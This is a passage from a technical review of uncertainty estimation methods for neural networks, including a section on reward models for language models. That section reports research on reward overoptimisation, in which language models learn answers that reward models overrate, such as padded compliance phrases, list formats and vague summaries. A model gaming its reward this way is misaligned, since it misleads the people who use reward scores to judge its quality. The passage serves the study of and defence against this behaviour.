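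DUQ trained on pictures of clothing detected handwritten digits with an AUROC of 95.5%, against 86.1% for an ensemble of five networks. When trained on CIFAR-10, it detected house numbers with an AUROC of 92.7%, against 93.3% for the ensemble. Without the penalty, DUQ's AUROC for house numbers was 86.1%, below an ordinary network's 90.6%. The penalty lowered DUQ's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.2% to 93.2%.

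DUQ saves computation only at prediction time, when it was about four times faster than the ensemble. Its penalty requires differentiating through a gradient, so a training epoch took 103 seconds, compared with 21 for one ordinary network and 105 for five. In the running example, DUQ would take about 490 GPU-hours to train.

DUQ can also be hard to train. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ did not reach reasonable quality on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet with a larger network until spectral normalisation replaced the gradient penalty.

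*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) keeps the ordinary softmax. Its method, DDU, trains a residual network with spectral normalisation and then fits one Gaussian per class to the features of the training examples. For a new input with features z, it computes the density

q(z) = Σ_c q(z | c) q(c)

where q(c) is the share of training examples in class c. A low density signals high epistemic uncertainty, and the user should then distrust the prediction. If the density is high, the entropy of the softmax measures the aleatoric uncertainty. The paper reports results on a par with deep ensembles. Fitting the Gaussians needs only a pass over the training data, but Liu and colleagues consider density methods of this kind too demanding for tasks with many classes. With 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, for example, the covariance matrices would have about 4 billion entries.

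### Calibration under distribution shift

*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels et al., 2021) found that single-pass methods detect out-of-distribution inputs well but are poorly calibrated under distribution shift. DUQ showed the same weakness in the 2020 SNGP tests, with an expected calibration error of 28.1% on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, compared with 23.9% for an ordinary network. SNGP did much better on these images, but its own developers ran the tests.

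DUQ's scores rank inputs by uncertainty but are not probabilities, and van Amersfoort and colleagues left a calibrated version to future work. DDU's density does not change the softmax probabilities, so an overconfident prediction stays overconfident even when the input's density is low.

These methods also depend on the architecture. The argument for spectral normalisation requires residual connections, and DDU makes further small changes to the standard residual network. The guarantee against collapse also requires corrections that change by less than their input does. Spectral normalisation does not ensure this when its limit is set to 3, the value that *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) takes from the DDU code. That paper instead fits the densities to features from intermediate layers, where the network has probably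 discarded less information.

A network should not always be sensitive to every change in its input. Van Amersfoort and colleagues describe a task in which the label depends on one measurement and a second measurement takes an extreme value. The network should flag the input if the second measurement is a medical test result, but it is right to ignore that measurement if it is the temperature on a distant planet. The network cannot learn which case applies from the training labels alone.

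Even so, DUQ and DDU are among the single-network methods that Gillis and Trappenberg rate highly for OOD detection, though the rating is qualitative.

### Evidential networks

Evidential networks also need only one pass. Like the prior networks of Malinin and Gales, they output a Dirichlet distribution over class probabilities, with no distribution over the weights. In the version that Sensoy and colleagues introduced in 2018, the network outputs an amount of evidence eₖ ≥ 0 for each class, and

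αₖ = eₖ + 1, pₖ = αₖ / S, uncertainty = K / S

where S is the sum of the αₖ. With ten classes and no evidence, every class gets a probability of 0.1 and the uncertainty is 1. With 90 units of evidence for one class, that class gets 0.91 and the uncertainty falls to 0.1.

Training a network to output the right amount of evidence is difficult because the data contain labels but not the uncertainty that the network should report. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman proved in 2023 that no loss computed from observed labels rewards honest distributions over probabilities the way proper scoring rules reward honest probabilities.

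For example, suppose one forecaster is certain that a coin is fair, while another is certain that it has either two heads or two tails and considers both equally likely. Both give heads a probability of 0.5 on the next toss, so they expect the same loss from any given report. The same report therefore minimises expected loss for both, even though honest reports of their beliefs about the coin would differ.

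Common losses don't train a network to report the right amount of evidence. Suppose the true chance of the first of two classes is 0.7. If the loss is the NLL averaged over the Dirichlet distribution, α = (7, 3) has an expected loss of 0.664 and α = (70, 30) has 0.616. The loss keeps falling towards 0.611 as the evidence grows, so training favours reporting no epistemic uncertainty. If the loss is instead the NLL of the average probabilities, both settings give the same expected loss. Developers often add a penalty on evidence, but the reported uncertainty then depends on the penalty's strength.

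The proof does not apply to deep ensembles, whose members each learn ordinary probabilities with a proper scoring rule. It also does not settle whether evidential networks can rank inputs usefully. *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) adds the density of the features to an evidential network and proves that, under certain conditions, the network's uncertainty reflects distance from the training data.

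*Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) replaces probability with possibility theory, which rates a prediction by the most plausible weights that could produce it instead of averaging over all weights. It reports results that match or beat those of leading networks that output distributions over probabilities.

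## Uncertainty in reward models for language models

Most of the tests so far used inputs that nobody had selected for their scores. A reward model predicts how much people would like a language model's answer, and developers then select or train for the answers with the highest predicted scores. This favours answers that the reward model overrates, so its errors do more damage than the same errors in an ordinary classifier.

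A reward model is usually a pretrained language model with a new last layer that outputs one number, the reward. To produce training data, people compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The Bradley–Terry model turns the rewards into a probability for that choice:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid( r(A) − r(B) )

Here r is the reward. If A has a reward of 2.0 and the other response has 0.5, A has an 82% chance of winning. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the recorded choices.

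### How optimisation exploits errors

The rewards have two common uses. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the user keeps the one with the highest reward. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the language model's weights so that high-reward answers become more likely. PPO usually includes a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model, which limits how far the answers can drift.

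Selecting the answer with the highest reward is enough to inflate that reward. Suppose 100 answers are equally good and the reward model's errors are independent Gaussians with a standard deviation of 1. The highest reward then overstates the answer's quality by 2.5 on average, or by 3.9 with 10,000 answers. The chosen answer is no worse than the others in this example, but in practice it can be much worse, because reward models make larger errors on answers unlike their training data. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) shows an answer from an over-trained model that repeats phrases about compliance, integrity and quality until it runs out of space. It scored 7.1 under the reward model and −0.9 under a larger, more reliable one.

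Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect by using a "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. The gold model labelled the training data for the proxy reward models and later scored the answers that the proxies rated highly. As optimisation against a proxy continued, the gold score rose at first and then fell. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimisation as the stage at which raising the proxy reward lowers the true reward. In the 2022 experiments, a KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score that reinforcement learning reached at a given KL divergence.

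### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

If the reward model is less certain about the answers it overrates, lowering their rewards should help. With an ensemble of reward models, the usual penalised reward is

r̃ = mean of the members' rewards − λ · variance of the members' rewards

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A stricter rule takes the lowest reward that any member gives. Suppose five reward models score two answers:

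| Answer | Rewards | Mean | Variance | Penalised reward (λ = 0.5) | Lowest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0, 3.2, 2.8, 3.1, 2.9 | 3.0 | 0.02 | 2.99 | 2.8 |
| B | 7.0, 1.0, 5.0, 2.0, 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.80 | 1.60 | 1.0 |

B has the higher mean, but A scores higher under both cautious rules. B would still come out ahead if λ were below about 0.21. If B is in fact the better answer, the penalty leads to choosing the worse one.

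Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that these rules are all special cases or approximations of one formula:

r̃ = −β log( average of e^(−r/β) over the members )

The formula gives the mean reward when β is very large and the lowest reward when β is very small. If the rewards follow a Gaussian distribution, it reduces to the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). For answer B and β = 1, the full formula gives 2.27 and the variance penalty gives 1.60. At β = 0.25, the full formula gives 1.40, but the variance penalty gives −5.6, which is far below the lowest reward from any member.

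The variance is also hard to estimate. For Gaussian rewards, Hahami and colleagues put its typical relative error at √(2/(K − 1)) for an ensemble of K members, which is 71% for five members. Reducing the error to 20% would take 51.

The Bradley–Terry probability depends only on the difference between two rewards, so two members of a reward model ensemble can make identical predictions even if one gives every answer a reward 5 higher than the other does. A variance penalty would count this offset as disagreement. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) prevent such offsets by adding a training term that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each comparison towards zero.

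### Results with full ensembles

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) adopted the gold-and-proxy design in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, with a gold model of 7 billion weights and proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion. Each ensemble had five proxies, built on the same pretrained model and trained on the same 46,000 prompts. The proxies differed only in the starting weights of the last layer and the order of the data. In some runs, Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the preference labels, because human raters often disagree at about that rate.

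In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single reward model by up to about 30% without label noise and about 75% with it. The paper's abstract gives 70% as the largest gain. The variance penalty and the lowest-reward rule showed no overoptimisation. The plain mean overoptimised when the labels were noisy, since one member that greatly overrates an answer can raise the average.

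With PPO, Coste and colleagues found that the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation on their own and prevented it when combined with a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to prevent it, which noticeably lowered the final gold score. The ensemble's advantage remained with larger reward models and more training data.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. These models performed almost equally well on ordinary test data. The largest, with 3 billion weights, chose the preferred summary 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when they selected answers that one model scored highly, the other models gave those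 answers lower scores, especially models from a different pretraining run.

They then measured how often a selected summary beat one from the unoptimised language model. The rate was 85.3% with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble of five that differed only in fine-tuning seed, and 90% with an ensemble of five that differed in pretraining seed. Varying only the fine-tuning seed therefore gave less than half the improvement of varying the pretraining seed, but the latter takes five pretraining runs, which is infeasible for most users. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, so these rates may be too high. When a separate language model was the judge, the reinforcement learning runs showed more overoptimisation.

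Some failures persisted even in ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds. Training for helpfulness raised the share of answers formatted as lists to about 50%, although only about 8% of the answers in the preference data had that format. Training for good summaries doubled their length. Training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter and removed numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong. Every ensemble member rewarded these changes, so disagreement between members could not reveal the failures.

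Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula for how much such shared errors limit an ensemble. If J members have errors of equal variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the error of their mean has variance

σ² · ( 1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J )

With ρ = 0.5, five members are equivalent to only 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred to just under two. Adding members therefore soon stops helping unless they make different mistakes.

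### Cheaper substitutes

A reward model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 GB at two bytes per weight. The table lists the estimated requirements of different methods for a model of this size, assuming 4,096 features in its last layer and 10 million weights in each LoRA adapter.

| Method | Memory | Work per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Five full reward models | 70 GB | Five forward passes |
| Five LoRA adapters on one model | 14.1 GB | Five forward passes |
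| Five linear output heads on one model | 14.0 GB | One forward pass |
| Laplace-LoRA | 14.0 GB plus the curvature factors | One forward and one backward pass |
| Last-layer formula | 14.1 GB | One forward pass |

LoRA ensembles thus save memory but not computation at prediction time. Yang and colleagues summarise an earlier comparison in which LoRA ensembles helped about as much as full ensembles in best-of-n sampling, while last-layer ensembles helped only a little. They also cite criticism that the members of ordinary LoRA ensembles are too alike, which led other researchers to add a training term to make the adapters differ more.

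Output heads did better in *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), which put three linear heads on a reward model with 1.3 billion weights. When PPO used an ordinary reward model, the gold score rose and then fell. The three heads improved on this with minimal extra computation. The earlier comparison used best-of-n sampling, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

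Yang and colleagues applied Laplace-LoRA, which fits a Gaussian to the fine-tuned adapter weights, to a reward model with 70 million weights. The backward passes that make this method impractical for generating text are less of a problem for a reward model, which has one output instead of tens of thousands. In best-of-n sampling, subtracting a multiple of the variance or standard deviation from the predicted reward improved the gold score over the same reward model without a penalty. The penalty also grew with the number of samples, as expected if selection favours unfamiliar answers.

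Combining Laplace-LoRA with an ensemble worked better than the ensemble alone. The penalty in that combination used only the variance that Laplace-LoRA assigned to each member, not the disagreement between members, so there may be room for improvement. The evidence is limited because it comes from one very small reward model judged by a gold model.

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, need only the features e that the reward model passes to its last layer:

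uncertainty = b · √( eᵀ M⁻¹ e ), with M = λI + Σ eᵢeᵢᵀ

The sum runs over all answers in the preference data, b is a constant, and λ here is a small stabilising constant, not the strength of the penalty. Suppose there are two features, λ = 1, and all 99 training answers have features (1, 0). A new answer with the same features has an uncertainty of 0.1b, while one with features (0, 1) has an uncertainty of b. With 4,096 features, the formula takes about 17 million multiplications per answer, compared with billions for the forward pass. The derivation assumes an infinitely wide network, and like other last-layer methods, this one can give misleading estimates when features collapse.

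Zhang and colleagues also look for the one plausible last layer that gives the language model's answers the lowest average reward. An ordinary penalty instead uses the worst plausible reward for each answer separately, even if no single plausible reward function could give all of them rewards that low. For example, if half of the answers have features (0, 1) and half have (0, −1), the ordinary penalty lowers all their rewards by b. But any change to the last layer that lowers the reward of one half raises that of the other by the same amount, so the average stays the same. On dialogue and summarisation tasks, they report better results than with ordinary PPO and with earlier uncertainty penalties, in evaluations that included human judgement.

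### Comparisons from 2026

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four of the approaches that need less computation: ensembles of small output networks, LoRA ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout before the last layer, and a last-layer Laplace approximation much like Zhang and colleagues' formula. The models tested had 0.6 to 32 billion weights, although the LoRA and dropout versions stopped at 4 billion because of the computation they required. The main score improves with confidence in correct preferences and worsens with confidence in wrong ones.

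The last-layer Laplace approximation had the best score in most settings but scored worse than the output networks on one of the three training datasets. The model's size and starting weights mattered more than the choice of method. Both methods that kept the language model fixed did much better when it had already been fine-tuned as a reward model on about 26 million comparisons. With a general-purpose model, they did worse than LoRA ensembles and dropout. This may explain why last-layer ensembles had looked weak in earlier work, which mostly started from general-purpose models.

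*RewardUQ* evaluates methods on fixed sets of comparisons and does not include reinforcement learning, so its results do not show which method works best when a language model is trained against the reward model. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) also found existing methods inconsistent. On three preference datasets, rewards selected using dropout or deep ensembles were generally more reliable than rewards selected at random, but both methods' performance varied with the dataset and the metric.

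### Doubt about the training procedure

Discussions of AI alignment have raised a more basic objection, that all these methods measure epistemic uncertainty as disagreement among models that one training procedure could produce, and so leave out doubt about the procedure itself. Suppose a developer collects preferences from people who read each answer for ten seconds. With enough data, a thousand reward models might agree almost perfectly, but only about which answers look good after ten seconds. More data of the same kind would not reveal the mistake, because no dataset contains the right answers about human values. On this view, a model's uncertainty should also cover how to interpret its training data. How to compute this uncertainty is an open problem.

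Afrin and Shihab support the objection by proving that an error that all the members share cannot be detected from their scores. If five reward models each score an answer at 4, its true quality may be 4, or it may be 1 with every model wrong by 3. The scores are identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires outside evidence, such as a program that checks the answer. A stronger reward model is not enough, because its own errors would look like errors shared by the ensemble. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) similarly treats reward hacking as a problem of making decisions with a misspecified model, which can arise even if the reward model fits the preference data well.

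Eisenstein and colleagues' lists are a practical example. Raters had shown no clear preference for the list format, which was about equally common among preferred and rejected answers. The reward models seem to have made the same error when extrapolating from the data. Coste and colleagues' more encouraging results do not refute the objection, because the same gold model supplied the training labels and judged the outcome. Apart from the random label noise, the labels therefore reflected exactly the quality that the experiment evaluated.

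Researchers can, however, make some of this uncertainty show up as disagreement between the ensemble's members by varying more of the procedure. Changing even the pretraining seed made the reward models disagree more and improved the ensemble. Using different architectures, groups of raters or instructions to raters might help further. The ensemble would still miss any mistake common to all the procedures used.

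### Searching for answers that fool the uncertainty estimate

A penalty on uncertainty also leads the optimiser to favour answers with a high estimated reward and a low estimated uncertainty, including those for which both estimates are wrong. This risk is greatest when the same number serves as score and confidence, as with a classifier's top probability, because any search that raises the score also raises the apparent confidence. A separate uncertainty estimate is harder to exploit, but a search can still exploit it because it is a fixed function.

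A small ensemble can underestimate uncertainty by chance. Suppose 1,000 answers are equally good and five reward models make independent Gaussian errors with standard deviation σ on each. For about 18 of the answers, the estimated variance will be less than a tenth of its true value. The highest mean reward among these 18 will be about 0.8σ too high, and that answer will receive almost no uncertainty penalty. Without any penalty, the highest mean reward among all 1,000 would be about 1.45σ too high, so the penalty helps in this example but leaves an error that the search can exploit.

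The attacks on image classifiers described earlier show that a search can lower a network's uncertainty. But those attacks used gradients to change pixels, while best-of-n sampling only chooses among answers sampled from the language model. A KL penalty also keeps reinforcement learning close to such answers. The image attacks may therefore exaggerate the danger for reward models.

Coste and colleagues provide the best evidence that penalties keep working when a language model is optimised against them. With noisy labels, the variance between ensemble members grew to about 2.5 times its starting value when PPO maximised the mean reward, but only to about 1.2 times when it maximised the penalised reward. Low variance alone is weak evidence, because the penalty trains the language model to produce it. But the gold score was also higher with the penalty, so the model had not simply found bad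 answers on which the reward models agreed. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) also describes language models finding answers that only some ensemble members wrongly score highly, and disagreement between members can reveal such answers.

Eisenstein and colleagues found the opposite case, in which optimisation led to answers that every ensemble member overrated. They attribute this to ensembles tending to underestimate uncertainty far from the training data, where optimisation tends to lead. They expect the same problem with Monte Carlo dropout and epinets, and recommend studying methods that measure distance from the preference data. Zhang and colleagues' formula measures this distance using the reward model's features. In a test with known true rewards, its uncertainty estimates tracked the gap between true and predicted rewards as overoptimisation set in.

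## The methods compared on quality and cost

Many methods that save training time need extra computation for every prediction, so they can't be ranked on a single measure of resource use. The table lists training compute, stored weights and forward passes relative to one ordinary network. It uses typical settings from the earlier tests, with five networks in each deep ensemble. The last column shows whether a method covers one mode of the loss or several.

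| Method | Training | Stored weights | Passes per prediction | Works on a finished network | Modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes | One |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | 1 | 5–50 | If it was trained with dropout | One |
| SWAG | 1–1.1 | 22 | 30 | Yes, with about ten more epochs | One |
| Snapshot ensemble (six) | 1 | 6 | 6 | No | Several, but related |
| MultiSWAG (five runs) | 5 | 110 | 100 | Only with five finished networks | Several |
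| Laplace, last layer | 1.01 | Just over 1 | 1 | Yes | One |
| Laplace, all layers (KFAC) | Just over 1 | About 3 | 1, plus a backward pass per output | Yes | One |
| Bayes by Backprop | About 2 | 2 | 10 or more | No | One |
| IVON | 1.2 | 2 | 1–64 | No | One |
| Variational last layer | About 1 | Just over 1 | 1 | Yes | One |
| BatchEnsemble (four) | 1.5–4 | 1.01 | 4, in one batch | No | Disputed |
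| Packed-Ensemble (four) | About 1 | 0.5–1 | 1 | No | Several, in smaller networks |
| MIMO | About 1 | 1 | 1 | No | Several, in one network |
| Masksembles (four) | 1–4 | 1 | 4 | No | Depends on the overlap |
| Epinet | 1.1 | 1.06 | Just over 1 | Yes | One |
| SNGP | Just over 1 | About 1 | 1, but about 60% slower | No | One |
| DUQ | About 5 | About 1 | 1 | No | One |
| DDU | About 1 | 1, plus a matrix per class | 1 | No | One |
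| Evidential network | About 1 | 1 | 1 | No | One |
| FALCON | About 2 | 1 | 1 | No | One |
| Deep ensemble | 5 | 5 | 5 | No | Several |
| Deep ensemble with one-step adversarial training | 10 | 5 | 5 | No | Several |

Someone with a finished network has few options, mainly temperature scaling, the Laplace approximation, a variational last layer and an epinet.

### Calibration as corruption grows

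In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) trained networks on clean data and tested them on increasingly distorted inputs. They rotated and shifted handwritten digits, and corrupted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs in 16 ways at five levels of severity. They also tested text and advertising data. The methods included temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, variational learning, versions of dropout and variational learning applied only to the last layer, and deep ensembles of ten networks.

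Every method's calibration got worse as the data shift became more severe. Deep ensembles did best on most measures, both with and without shift, and about five networks seemed to be enough. Variational learning looked promising on small images but was hard to get working on ImageNet.

Temperature scaling worked well on clean data but fell behind on shifted data, because the temperature stays fixed at the value chosen for clean data. Suppose a two-class network has a typical gap of 4 between its logits and is right 88% of the time. A temperature of 2 then gives the correct confidence, 0.88. If blur reduces the gap to 3 and the accuracy to 65%, the confidence falls only to 0.82. Correcting it would take a temperature of 4.8, but finding that value requires labelled blurred images.

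In their July 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg call this study the canonical demonstration that ensembles degrade most gracefully, and conclude that calibration on familiar data is a weak guide to calibration under shift. Ensembles can still degrade sharply, however. In the 2026 BatchEnsemble test, heavy corruption raised the deep ensemble's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.007 to 0.206.

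### How many networks a method is worth

A difference of 0.02 in negative log-likelihood (NLL) can be large on one dataset and trivial on another. Ashukha and colleagues therefore converted each method's score into a number of independently trained networks, which they call the deep ensemble equivalent (DEE). For a method that averages k predictions, it is

DEE(k) = the smallest l ≥ 1 for which a deep ensemble of l networks scores at least as well

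A method's deep ensemble equivalent (DEE) is the number of networks a deep ensemble needs to match its log-likelihood, with each measured at its best temperature. Linear interpolation between ensemble sizes allows fractional values. For example, if deep ensembles of two and three networks have negative log-likelihoods of 0.72 and 0.68, a method that reaches 0.70 by averaging 50 predictions has a DEE of 2.5, although it takes 20 times as many forward passes as an ensemble of that size.

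Tuning the temperature before comparing networks matters because it can reverse their ranking. Suppose one two-class network is right 80% of the time but always predicts with confidence 0.99, while another is right 75% of the time and always predicts with confidence 0.80. Their NLLs are 0.93 and 0.57, so the less accurate network looks better. Setting each network's temperature, a single number, to its best value changes their confidences to 0.80 and 0.75 and their NLLs to 0.50 and 0.56, which puts the more accurate network ahead.

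On ImageNet, Ashukha and colleagues gave each member of a deep ensemble a different random crop of the image, a technique called test-time augmentation. This made the log-likelihood worse at the default temperature but better at the tuned one. To tune fairly, they split the test set in half, chose the temperature on one half, scored the method on the other, and averaged over five random splits.

They tested four architectures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a 50-layer residual network on ImageNet, and the methods fell into three groups below deep ensembles:

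- Snapshot ensembles and cyclical SGLD, which adds noise to training so that the saved weights resemble samples from the posterior, came closest.
- SWAG and fast geometric ensembling, which saves networks from short learning-rate cycles around one solution, came next.
- Monte Carlo dropout, the KFAC Laplace approximation and variational learning came last. On three of the CIFAR architectures, ordinary networks at the best temperature mostly matched them.

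Many popular methods needed dozens of passes to match an ensemble of only a few networks. The first group was the exception on CIFAR, where its DEE rose almost in proportion to the number of saved networks. With a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, about 70 snapshots matched an ensemble of 100 independent networks. Ashukha and colleagues take this as a sign that the independent networks may have been undertrained. On ImageNet, the snapshot ensemble soon stopped improving, which they attribute to a poorly chosen learning-rate schedule.

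With cycles of 50 epochs, training those 70 snapshots would take 3,500 epochs, nearly as many as 12 ordinary runs of 300. The DEE at a given number of passes does not include this training, because it compares methods only by the compute they use for prediction.

In their survey, Gillis and Trappenberg rate snapshot ensembles below deep ensembles, though they inferred the rating partly from the method's structure. They write that the snapshots typically stay within one basin of the loss. But the DEE results on CIFAR, and the higher loss that Huang and colleagues found between snapshots, suggest that snapshots can reach different modes if the cycles are long enough.

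The DEE results are limited because the study covers only familiar data. The tuned log-likelihood also had a correlation of more than 0.95 with accuracy, so a high DEE may mostly mean that a method classifies more images correctly.

### What near-exact sampling found

Most of these methods approximate the Bayesian average, so we can also compare them by how closely they match it. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, did this for networks of modest size, using 512 of Google's TPU processors. Their method, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, treats the weights as the position of a ball rolling over the loss surface. It gives the ball a random push, follows its path using gradients from the whole training set, and then accepts or rejects the point where it stops. In the long run, the accepted points are samples from the posterior. The method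 takes too much computation for practical use, but it provides a reference for judging the other methods.

On data similar to the training data, the near-exact average predicted better than both ordinary training and deep ensembles. Deep ensembles matched its predictive distributions about as closely as a standard small-batch sampling method did, and more closely than variational learning with independent weights. None of the low-compute methods reproduced the near-exact average well, and Gillis and Trappenberg read the study as confirming that approximations that use little compute often differ substantially from the posterior.

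On corrupted images, especially noisy ones, the near-exact average often did worse than an ordinary network, contrary to what many researchers expected. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues explained why in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, also from 2021. In MNIST, for example, the corner pixels are always black, so the data don't constrain the weights attached to them, and the posterior for those weights is the same as the prior. Suppose 100 such pixels feed one hidden unit and each weight has a prior standard deviation of 1. On clean digits, these pixels contribute nothing. If noise raises them all to 0.5, their total contribution has a standard deviation of 5, which can swamp the signal from the digit. Ordinary training with weight decay pushes the same weights to zero, so noise in the corners has no effect.

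Weight decay protects the members of a deep ensemble in the same way, so resemblance to the exact posterior is probably not why ensembles hold up under shift. It also means that approximating the posterior more closely, with the usual priors, does not necessarily give safer predictions.

### The case against paying for an ensemble

An ensemble is more accurate than its individual members, but Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) found in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* that a single larger network could match an ensemble's accuracy, uncertainty estimates and robustness.

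They plotted performance on shifted data against performance on familiar data for many single networks and ensembles. The ensembles followed the same trend, so an ensemble was about as robust as any single network with the same performance on familiar data. They also found that disagreement between members contributed little to the quality of the uncertainty on unfamiliar data. Members disagreed most on inputs where a larger network would also have improved the prediction, so the disagreement seemed to reflect the difficulty of the input rather than a separate benefit of ensembling.

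The strong correlation between tuned log-likelihood and accuracy in the DEE study fits this view. Ensembles may still be worthwhile, though, because a larger network also needs more computation. Doubling the width of every layer roughly quadruples the weights and operations, as does replacing one network with an ensemble of four. Kondratyuk, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *When Ensembling Smaller Models is More Efficient than Single Large Models*, had already found image classifiers for which the ensemble gave better accuracy with fewer operations. Ensemble members can also train on separate machines, and ensembling remains an option when a larger network would not fit in memory.

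Some applications also need the disagreement between ensemble members. The penalty for uncertain rewards in the previous section requires several predictions for each answer, and one larger reward model provides only one. Abe and colleagues' results concern classifiers, so they provide little evidence about this use.

Different kinds of network can have the same accuracy but different calibration under shift. On CIFAR-100, SNGP was as accurate as an ordinary network, but its ECE on corrupted images was less than a quarter of the ordinary network's. So the trend that Abe and colleagues found weakens the case for ensembles, but it doesn't show that a better uncertainty method has to be more accurate.

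Rahaman and Thiery (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, raised a different objection, that averaging well-calibrated members produces an underconfident ensemble. Suppose two classes are equally common, and two networks each predict a class with 80% confidence and are right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree in 68% of cases and are then right 94% of the time (0.64 / 0.68), but their average confidence is still 80%. When they disagree, the average is 50%, which is well calibrated. The ensemble therefore has an ECE of about 0.10, although each member has an ECE of zero.

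Averaging first and fitting the temperature afterwards fixes this. In this example, a temperature of 0.5 raises 0.80 to 0.94 and leaves 0.5 unchanged, so the ensemble becomes perfectly calibrated. The effect is smaller in real networks because they share many of their errors. The objection is a good reason not to judge an ensemble by its uncorrected ECE, but it is a weak argument against ensembles when the user has a few hundred labelled examples to fit the temperature.

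### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Most of these comparisons used residual networks. In *Torch-Uncertainty*, Lafage, Laurent and colleagues (2025) introduced a software library for uncertainty methods and also tested it on newer architectures. For image classification, they pretrained a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on 13 million images and fine-tuned it on ImageNet. They ran the whole process three times to get a three-member ensemble. "Coverage" is the share of images the model can answer, starting with those it is most confident about, while keeping its error rate at 5%. The AUROC columns are for images that look very different from the training classes (far) or fairly similar to them (near).

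| Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | Coverage | AUROC, far | AUROC, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 80.7% | 0.71 | 0.01 | 64.2% | 90.8% | 78.0% |
| With temperature scaling | 80.7% | 0.71 | 0.01 | 64.2% | 90.4% | 77.7% |
| Deep ensemble (three) | 82.2% | 0.65 | 0.03 | 67.6% | 92.1% | 78.8% |
| With temperature scaling | 82.2% | 0.65 | 0.01 | 67.9% | 91.2% | 78.0% |
| Packed-Ensemble | 79.2% | 0.78 | 0.01 | 62.0% | 89.8% | 76.4% |
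| MIMO | 80.6% | 0.72 | 0.02 | 65.7% | 89.1% | 78.1% |

The paper labels the ECE column as percentages, but the values are almost certainly fractions, since sampling noise alone would push the ECE above 0.01% on a test set of about 49,500 images.

The single transformer was already well calibrated, so temperature scaling had nothing to correct. Averaging three such networks raised the ECE from 0.01 to 0.03, and temperature scaling brought it back down, as expected from Rahaman and Thiery's argument. Scaling also removed most of the ensemble's small advantage in detecting unfamiliar images. The scaled ensemble still had better accuracy and NLL than the single transformer, and it answered about 3.7 percentage points more of the images at the same error rate.

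The Packed-Ensemble did worse than a single network on every measure except ECE. Some of the researchers who ran this comparison also invented Packed-Ensembles, so they had no obvious motive to make the method look bad. The result supports the earlier suspicion that splitting a network works only when the network has spare capacity.

Test-time augmentation worked well in the DEE study, where a single ImageNet network that averaged its predictions over several random crops came close to a deep ensemble of the same size. It did badly with the transformer, cutting accuracy to 75.1% and raising the ECE to 0.24. The crops may have been too severe, since Ashukha and colleagues traced their own calibration problem to extreme crops and fixed it with milder ones.

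Lafage and colleagues also trained networks to label every pixel of synthetic street scenes. All the ensembles had four members, and dropout used ten passes. "Overlap" is the average overlap between predicted and true regions, and the AUROC measures how well each method detects unfamiliar objects.

| Method | Overlap | NLL | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 71.6% | 0.18 | 0.5% | 81.3% |
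| Monte Carlo dropout | 68.8% | 0.21 | 1.5% | 83.2% |
| MIMO | 71.0% | 0.20 | 0.4% | 80.1% |
| BatchEnsemble | 64.9% | 0.24 | 2.7% | 83.4% |
| Masksembles | 67.6% | 0.21 | 2.1% | 83.3% |
| Packed-Ensemble | 71.9% | 0.19 | 1.9% | 82.6% |
| Deep ensemble | 74.9% | 0.17 | 1.6% | 84.0% |

The deep ensemble again made the best predictions but had a higher ECE than a single network. Lafage and colleagues attribute this to the data augmentation used in training. Averaging members that were already well calibrated could also have raised the ECE, and the table doesn't include a temperature-scaled ensemble, which would help decide between the two explanations. Dropout, Masksembles and BatchEnsemble detected unfamiliar objects better than a single network but labelled familiar scenes worse, which is a poor tradeoff for most users.

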